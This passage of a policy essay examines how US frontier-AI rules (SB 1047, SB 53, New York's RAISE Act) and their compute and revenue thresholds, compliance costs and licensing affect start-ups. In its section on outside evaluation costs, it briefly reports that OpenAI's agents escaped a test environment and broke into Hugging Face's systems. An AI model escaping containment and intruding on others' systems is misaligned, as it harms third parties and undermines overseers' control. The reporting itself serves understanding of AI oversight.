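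NTIA's 2024 plan only partly supports the exemption. It recommended testing leading closed models to predict what open ones would soon be able to do, but it also wanted the government to decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. That would be too late for weights already in circulation. The White House had still not published the framework in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covered among the unknowns.

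Federal agencies have been less welcoming to Chinese open models, which many US companies use because they are cheap. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Americans would have needed a government licence to use the laboratories' technology. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the department had not done so by mid-October 2026.

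By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The notice itself would cost almost nothing, but it is meant to discourage use, and a start-up that gave up a cheap Chinese model might have to pay more for an American one. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

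Large companies have also taken up the competition argument. Microsoft's joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Mozilla, but not Anthropic. The signatories admitted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need capable models too and that dependence on a few closed models creates its own points of failure.

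The list of names is a reason for some caution, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines for the same purpose. The argument could still be right, since start-ups can save money on models while the cloud providers earn more from hosting them. But their support suggests that the largest suppliers do not expect open weights to threaten their position.

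Federal purchasing rules may also matter. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

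## Whether start-ups would have crossed the thresholds

Judging by the bill's text and some arithmetic, very few start-ups would have fallen under SB 1047, and any that did would have been spending more than $100 million on computing power for a single model. a16z misread several of the definitions, but it found a gap in the June rules on fine-tuning, which Wiener closed in August. By 2026 the compute threshold had a different problem, because many models from a leading lab fell below it.

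### What 10^26 operations cost

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept both June conditions for a new model: training had to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power, not counting salaries or data. Developers had to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company could not get under the threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

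The cost of 10^26 operations depends on the chips' speed and rental price. In practice, a leading chip of 2024 performed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

1. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip.
2. That is about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 25,000 chips.
3. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $139 million, so the bill applies.
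4. If the price falls below about $1.44, the run costs less than $100 million and the bill no longer applies.

When computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so a developer can train a larger model before the bill applies:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute above which the bill applies |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
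| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

Faster chips at the same rent also lower the cost of reaching 10^26 operations. So do number formats that store less detail, which let a chip perform about twice as many operations a second. The bill counted all operations alike, so a developer using such a format could reach 10^26 for about half the money. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation.

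As soon as Wiener added the dollar test, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it made the 10^26 figure effectively irrelevant. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. On the lower estimate, a developer could already have gone somewhat past 10^26 in 2024 without falling under the bill.

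There would also have been some room to argue over whether a run near the cost threshold had crossed it. In the example, the same run would cost $97 million at $1.40 an hour and $139 million at $2, and the developer would have been the first to assess the average price. The price used would have mattered to a few companies with very large budgets, but not to a start-up spending $5 million.

### What a16z claimed about coverage

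In its August letter to Wiener, a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, it said that many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

A start-up that raises $150 million cannot spend it all on one training run, because it also has to pay its staff, run its models for customers and carry out experiments. If it spends half the money on training and a third of that on its largest run, the run costs $25 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that even GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, though the figure would be higher at cloud prices. a16z did not name a start-up that had spent $100 million on computing power for a single model.

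The venture capital firm a16z also counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. It predicted that the number of models under the bill would at least triple within a year. But the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three from scratch, so the relevant thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million. The firm did not claim that any of the three had crossed both.

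The broadest claim, from a16z, was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law", because "covered model derivatives" had no threshold. The definition of a derivative did include lightly modified copies. But the duties fell on developers, and the June text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one, with enough computing power.

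If Meta had released a covered version of Llama and a ten-person company had fine-tuned it on court filings, the company's copy would have been a derivative. Meta would have had to take reasonable precautions against harm such copies might cause, and the company would have had no duties as a developer.

a16z further argued that cheaper computing would bring start-ups under the bill. It compared SB 1047 to export controls from the 1990s that restricted computers above a certain speed and would apply to today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold on its own, such as the one in the March version of the bill. It doesn't work against the June version, because a computer that became cheap enough to sell as a phone would have failed a price test long before. Cheaper chips would have taken start-ups further from the $100 million line for any given amount of compute.

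### Fine-tuning and the $10 million floor

The June bill had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, as a16z pointed out, but its compute threshold was still very high. Reaching 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million at the chip speed and $2 price used above.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that 50 to 100 training examples came to roughly 200,000 tokens. It also cited leaked figures, which may be unreliable, putting GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. If that training took about 10^25 operations and each token of fine-tuning takes as many operations as a token of training, 200,000 tokens take about 1.5 × 10^17 operations, roughly one 200-millionth of the threshold.

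From 2027, the new Frontier Model Division could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning, and no dollar minimum would have limited how far. If it had chosen 10^23 operations, a start-up could have become the developer of a covered model by spending about $139,000 to fine-tune one.

The Division might well have wanted a lower figure. The committee's staff doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of modified copies, and gave the Division the power to change the threshold partly so that it could respond to evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. The bill required new thresholds to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm, so a16z overstated the problem when it wrote that the bill put no requirements or guardrails on this power. But those conditions would still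 have allowed a threshold that start-ups could cross.

The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million in computing costs for fine-tuning and removed the Division. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have set the compute thresholds instead. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the $10 million minimum.

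At $2 per chip-hour, the floor made no immediate difference, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations already cost four times as much as the floor. But it limited the regulator, because even if the agency had set the compute threshold close to zero, a company could have used about 7 × 10^24 operations at that price without becoming a developer.

Another change dealt with open models that several companies had fine-tuned in turn. Calvin wrote that only a company's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a model would therefore have had no duties, even if someone else had already spent $9 million fine-tuning it. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up a large run to avoid the law.

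The final wording seems to have contained a mistake. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards was not a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives would not have covered it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is presumably what the drafters meant. Under either definition, the start-up that did the cheap fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer.

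### Training costs and the models of 2026

a16z was right that training runs were growing fast. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would use about 1.2 × 10^26 a year later.

Spending on training grew more slowly than the amount of computing used, because computing became cheaper. For the most compute-intensive models, it still grew about 2.4-fold a year, according to Cottier and colleagues. A developer that spent $20 million on its largest run in 2024 and kept that pace would spend $48 million in 2025 and $115 million in 2026. So a start-up trying to keep up with the leaders might have come under the bill within about two years, though by then it would have been a heavily funded company like Anthropic, which people also called a start-up.

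Forecasts suggested that fixed compute thresholds would apply to more and more models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, similarly concluded that regulators would have to either handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. These forecasts are about models rather than companies, and one large company may release several models a year. They also don't account for a dollar threshold like SB 1047's.

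Figures from Anthropic point to the opposite problem. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

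Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore have fallen outside SB 1047 as passed, although the bill's drafters had not wanted to exempt companies like Anthropic.

Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but that might not have brought smaller models under the bill. On the assumptions above, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations costs about $83 million, so the $100 million test would still have exempted it. Only the legislature could have changed the cost test. The Assembly committee had foreseen the problem in June 2024, when it wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm.

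Mowshowitz had hoped that the dollar test would do little damage because the biggest models would soon use far more computing power than $100 million could buy. He may be right about those models, but Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer can advance the frontier without building one that large. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion. Both may be right, because Amodei was talking about the industry and Kaplan was talking about most of Anthropic's released models.

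Some of Kaplan's other data show more clearly how a model can improve without more pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Much of the improvement can come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the model further by rewarding good results. This also uses compute, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure included it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

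In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, revised an earlier guess that some Claude Opus models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov still thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. A regulator could demand the real figures, but rivals and journalists would struggle to check whether a developer had wrongly treated itself as exempt.

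The March version of SB 1047 would have covered more of Anthropic's models because it also applied to any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But as algorithms improved, start-ups would also have reached that level with much less money. The early bill exempted models that a developer could show were not hazardous, so a start-up might have escaped most duties, but it would have had to show this first. Wiener's dollar test gave start-ups more certainty but would have missed efficient frontier models.

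*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the government, which could then look at tests of the model before deciding on further duties. A low threshold would therefore burden start-ups less, since one that crossed it might only have to send a notice. The threshold would still need to be low enough to include the models that might warrant further duties.

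### Revenue and spending as alternatives

SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, has thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. According to the National Law Review, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties apply only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute as its threshold. It would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. a16z's point about how much money start-ups raise would have been stronger against this bill, because the bill counts a year's spending and not just one large training run.

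The three tests give different answers for the following invented companies, assuming the same chips at $2 an hour:

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53's heaviest duties | Michigan's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes an open model for $2 million and has little other spending | No | No | No |
| Company with $20 million in revenue that spends $150 million training one model | Yes | No | Yes |
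| Lab with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations and $83 million, and which spends over $100 million a year | No | No | Yes |

A revenue test treats a struggling start-up the same as a lab with $2 billion from investors and almost nothing to sell yet. It protects young companies better than SB 1047 would have, but it could also exempt a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model from the heaviest duties. Counting affiliates' revenue helps if a large company controls the newcomer.

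The lab in the last row shows why adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold cannot fix the problem with efficient models. A company has to exceed both, so the second threshold can only reduce the number of companies covered. A revenue threshold alone would cover the lab, but also a supermarket chain that trained a small model to predict demand. The revenue threshold would need another condition, such as minimum spending on a model or signs of dangerous abilities in testing.

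California's lawmakers wanted a definition that is simple, that outsiders can check and that lets a company know early whether it is covered. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists these among the factors the department must consider when it reviews SB 53's definitions each year. Last year's revenue does well on all three, at least for a company that publishes its accounts. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but outsiders mostly have to guess how much it will use. Test results may be the closest to what matters for safety, but nobody has them before training.

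In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected the annual review to deal mainly with scope creep, as more models crossed 10^26. Kaplan's figures give the department a reason to also consider the opposite problem, that the threshold may cover too few models. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that included baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these standards without a size test, they would apply to the small developers that SB 1047 did not cover.

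## What compliance costs, and whether it entrenches incumbents

Studies of earlier regulations give some support to the claim that compliance favours large firms, but mostly for rules that small firms also had to obey. Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI duties are rough, and amount to a few percent or less of the cost of a large training run.

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* is the classic statement of the claim that regulation entrenches incumbents. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

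Stigler did not think that the largest firms always gained most from regulation. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market.

Fifty years later, a contributor to ProMarket wrote that Stigler had overclaimed. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman took the milder view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials required by the Food and Drug Administration more easily than small ones can, and the bank rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman's view fits SB 1047 better than Stigler's, since most large AI companies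 opposed the bill.

### Compliance costs by size of firm

If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, the smallest firms should spend the largest share of their money on it. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested this with payroll data for 2002 to 2014.

1. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each one related to regulation.
2. They combined the scores into a figure for each occupation, such as compliance officer or environmental technician.
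3. They applied those figures to wages at about 1.2 million workplaces, which gave the share of each firm's wage bill that went on compliance.

The average firm spent between 1.34 and 3.33 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance work is defined. Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share, 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about a quarter higher than that of the smallest.

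Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Many rules exempt small businesses or treat them more lightly, so costs rise as a firm grows out of the exemptions. Very large firms can then save money by giving compliance work to specialists. Lighter enforcement against small firms did not seem to matter.

This is the best evidence that exemptions protect small firms in practice. It also suggests that a threshold is hardest on a developer that has just crossed it and is still too small to spread the cost of compliance.

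The data leave out some costs that matter for new firms. Trebbi and colleagues studied existing firms, so they could not count founders who gave up before starting. They did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules, and they left out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In industry surveys, those payments made up only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but a start-up with no lawyer of its own probably relies more on outside help.

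### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Economists have closely studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations collect and share personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so even a tiny company could owe millions.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, video hosting and audience measurement. They visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to be a user in France. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly because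 Google and Facebook gained market share.

By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall. The exception was advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so even after the number returned to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to check this. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

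Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). If both regions had started with 100 deals a month and the US had risen to 110, the EU would have had about 81. The relative fall was larger for ventures less than three years old (30.3 percent) and for early-stage deals (34 percent).

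When a study compares only two regions, some other European problem can look like an effect of the law. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, since a general slump in Europe should have hurt both. They found a 19.2 percent relative decline in financing rounds with US investors but no EU ones in the European industries most exposed to the law. This result is narrower than the first, but it makes a real effect on investment more likely.

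Some start-ups benefited. Investment in European privacy and security companies rose by 50 percent after the law, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. AI safety rules might similarly create business for small firms that test models.

The most dramatic and most disputed result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The paper concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent.

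In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blamed much of this on Google, which had begun its first large purge of outdated apps at about the same time. More than a month before enforcement began, the Play Store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store, which served the same European users, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought they came too early or too late to explain the exits.

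The Oxford reply makes it hard to attribute the whole figure of a third to the law. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, and Google's purge doesn't explain their answers as easily. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true shares may be higher.

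All this shows that a broad rule can hurt small technology firms, at least for a while. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the GDPR had no equivalent of a $100 million threshold:

- The app developers had to comply themselves, even if they worked alone. Many had to pay for legal advice or appoint a data protection officer.
- The young ventures whose funding fell were mostly companies that the law covered or soon would.
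- The small web vendors also had to comply, but they lost business because of decisions their customers made. This could happen to exempt AI companies too.

### Estimates for frontier AI developers

Some widely repeated figures on the cost of AI rules concern different duties from those of a company that trains a frontier model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some types of system. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year.

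The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains no cost figure, and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The US Commerce Department estimated that the reporting rule that followed from Executive Order 14110 would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered, and that it would cover at most 15. That comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists advising California used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

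Three business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) also quotes a company head who expected compliance to cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she had no obvious experience of training frontier models.

Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He suspected that officials underestimate compliance costs, so he asked three chatbots to estimate them in the role of a compliance officer. Claude's estimate for the Commerce rule was 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. The official figure of 333 hours falls within that range, though none of the chatbots' figures is a measurement.

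Official estimates can be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a government audit that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Across the whole economy, though, Trebbi and colleagues found that payroll data imply between 49 and 121 percent of the hours federal agencies had predicted, which does not suggest that agencies always guess low.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart used the same method on the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which he opposed. The chatbots' estimates of compliance time ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. Even 2,810 hours would cost only about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the highest rate in his earlier article.

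The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed estimate for models of this size. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, so it had a reason to hope for a low figure. It priced the strictest draft of the EU's duties then under negotiation, and it used San Francisco salaries. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it expected a developer to pay:

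- €644,000 for internal tests, by five extra staff working for a little over five months;
- €410,000 for outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

The total compliance cost is €1.41 million, or roughly $1.5 million. For a smaller model trained with 10^24 operations, it would be about €820,000. The cost therefore less than doubles when training compute grows a hundredfold, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. The Future Society put the cost at 0.07 percent of total investment for the larger model and 1.34 percent for the smaller one.

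Those percentages look especially low because the total investment, almost €2 billion for the larger model, includes buying the chips. A developer that rents chips at $2 per chip-hour might pay $139 million for the same run, and $1.5 million is about 1 percent of that.

The estimate also assumes that the developer already employs people to attack its models and look for dangerous behaviour. Large labs do, but a newcomer may not. Hiring five specialists at the top salary in the analysis, about €425,000 each, would add roughly $2.3 million a year and bring the newcomer's total to $3.8 million. The same rule could therefore cost a new developer more than twice as much as an established one.

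The cost of outside evaluation is the hardest to estimate, because in 2023 academics and non-profits did most of this work and there was no real market for it. A recent case gives a rough idea. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. At the top salary above, those 18 person-days would cost about €31,000.

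But that investigation was narrow. The researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). A full audit would cost more, and how much more depends partly on the developer. In the paper's simulated audits, auditors could sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more queries and computing power, but access to the inside of the model was decisive in detecting whether a developer had faked the model's answers. A developer that guards its secrets closely may therefore have to pay for a longer audit, or get one that misses more.

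The state laws add costs that The Future Society did not estimate. Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices. New York will charge developers fees to fund a new enforcement office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If such an office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, more than the whole estimate above. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that, from January 2027, large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

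Developers may avoid some duplicate work. All three states let them meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal framework when the firm wrote in September 2026, so most of the reduction in work was still to come.

### The same cost for different developers

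The table assumes that a developer releases one large model a year and pays $1.5 million to comply. Since that estimate may be far too low, another column uses $10 million. The $10 billion lab and the $5 million developer are hypothetical. The start-up funding figure, about $36 million, is the average for Californian AI start-ups that raised money in the first seven months of 2024, calculated from NVCA data.

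| Compared with | $1.5 million a year | $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 million training run | 1.5% | 10% |
| Revenue of a leading lab ($10 billion) | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Revenue of a developer with $500 million | 0.3% | 2% |
| Average funding of a Californian AI start-up ($36 million) | 4% | 27% |
| Revenue of a small developer ($5 million) | 30% | 200% |

The cost ranges from trivial to ruinous, but the companies in the last two rows would almost never have to pay it. A start-up with $36 million can't spend $100 million on a training run, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. The last two rows show the cost under a rule with no size threshold, or with a threshold that a regulator could lower without limit. Critics who quoted the cost as a percentage of a small firm's revenue assumed such a rule, while supporters who called the cost negligible assumed that the threshold would hold.

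The hardest case for supporters is a newcomer that spends $100 million on training before it has much revenue. Such a company has already raised more than $100 million, and an extra $1.5 million, or even $3.8 million, in compliance costs would rarely change its investors' minds. An extra $10 million might, if the company had barely raised enough.

A threshold can also discourage growth. Trebbi and colleagues cite European research showing that unusually many firms stay small when heavier rules apply above a certain size. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. A company of that size would have little reason to limit its growth to save 0.3 percent of its revenue.

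Delay could cost more than any of these items, and the estimates leave it out. If a new model would earn $20 million a month, an extra month of auditing would cost about 13 times as much as the $1.5 million of tests and paperwork. An established lab can live on sales of its older models meanwhile. A newcomer with only one model must still pay for staff and chips, but it earns nothing until the audit is finished. If safety duties do entrench incumbents at the frontier, delay is a more likely cause than the direct costs of compliance.

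### Costs for firms below a threshold

A safety rule may still affect an exempt start-up through its contracts. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. In response, a lab might require its customers to report misuse within 24 hours, keep detailed logs and pay for any harm they cause. A ten-person company that builds on the lab's model would have no duties under the law, but it would have to accept those terms or find another model. Finding one would be easier if more labs were competing for its business.

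Customers' concerns about compliance can also hurt start-ups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors after the GDPR partly because a large vendor may offer better compliance and so less legal risk. A hospital might likewise buy an AI product directly from Google instead of from a start-up whose paperwork its lawyers don't recognise, even if the law exempted the start-up.

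Suppliers may also leave a market that matters little to them. Websites with a small share of EU users dropped more vendors than websites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines depended on a company's worldwide revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalties would have depended on what a developer spent on a model, excluding labor, regardless of how many of its users were in California. A developer with few customers in California might have decided they weren't worth the risk, leaving start-ups there with one fewer model to build on.

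Investors react to uncertainty as well as to cost. Jia, Jin and Wagman thought some investors held back because nobody knew what regulators would accept as compliance. Deals in companies that sell to consumers fell even before the GDPR took effect, so investors can respond to a rule in advance. Investors in an exempt AI start-up may have the same worry, because they hope it will one day grow large enough for the rule to apply.

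Investors may also fear that lawmakers will extend the rule to smaller firms later. New York's record since 2025 is mixed. Its legislature narrowed the group of large developers by adopting the $500 million revenue test, but the same amendments require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report with a new model (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so it should cost little. Investors have more reason to worry about California, where Governor Newsom proposed baseline standards for all AI companies in November 2026.

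## Licences, audits and disclosure: how the type of rule changes the effect on competition

A safety rule can hold up a new developer's product only if somebody has the power to stop the release, as a licensing agency does and an office that only collects reports does not. Both sides in 2024 tended to ignore this distinction. TechFreedom described SB 1047 as a licensing scheme, and Reed's forecast that only a handful of competitors would survive was about a federal licence, which the bill did not contain. Supporters called the bill's duties light even in June, when the text required an outside auditor's approval before release.

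### What each type of rule asks of a newcomer

Registration requires less than a disclosure duty, because a company only has to tell a government office that it is training or releasing a large model. In an independent audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer has done what the law or its own safety plan requires.

| Instrument | What a new developer does before release | Who can refuse or delay it | How incumbents can influence the decision |
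|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Files its name and basic facts about the model | Nobody, if filing is enough | By lobbying over which models count |
| Disclosure | Publishes or sends in a safety plan and test results | Nobody, though a false report may bring a penalty | By shaping what a standard report contains |
| Independent audit | Hires an auditor and opens its records | The auditor, but only if the law ties release to a pass | By helping to write the audit standards, and as the auditors' biggest clients |
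| Licence | Applies, submits the model and waits | The government | By advising on the standards, supplying the agency's experts and lobbying over individual decisions |

Suppose a small lab finishes its first large model on 1 March. Under registration or disclosure rules, it can file and launch the same day. Under a licence, it must wait for the agency's approval. If the agency can examine one model a month, and four large labs each submit three a year, those models take up all its time. A thirteenth model makes the queue longer for everyone, but the large labs have older products to sell while they wait. A licence can therefore protect incumbents even if the agency is honest, charges nothing and approves every application.

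The effect of an audit depends on its timing. A yearly audit of a developer's safety practices costs money but doesn't delay releases, while an audit that the developer must pass before release works much like a licence. Auditors might also serve their largest clients first, because a lab that needs several models audited a year brings them more business than a newcomer with one.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined the same four instruments in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and found weaknesses in all of them. Disclosure achieves little unless somebody can check the information and act on it. Registration requires a workable definition of which systems must register. Audits need agreed standards and auditors who are independent of the companies that pay them. A licensing agency needs technical expertise that the government lacks, and its requirements may burden small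 organisations most.

Registration and disclosure rules leave newcomers free to enter the market, but they don't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A government that wants to stop such a release needs some power to intervene, and the effect on competition then depends on how often it uses that power and against whom.

### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman gave licensing its best-known endorsement on 16 May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He was less definite in his written testimony, where he asked the government to consider either licensing or registration, which would affect a newcomer very differently. He did not think the models of the time needed a licence. At the same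 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, so large companies disagreed about licensing from the start.

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published later that month, proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for operators of the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks and have experts test the model before release. The data centre licence could have affected competition more than the model licence. Microsoft already ran some of the world's largest data centres and had the staff to meet security rules, while a small cloud company would have had to build up that capacity.

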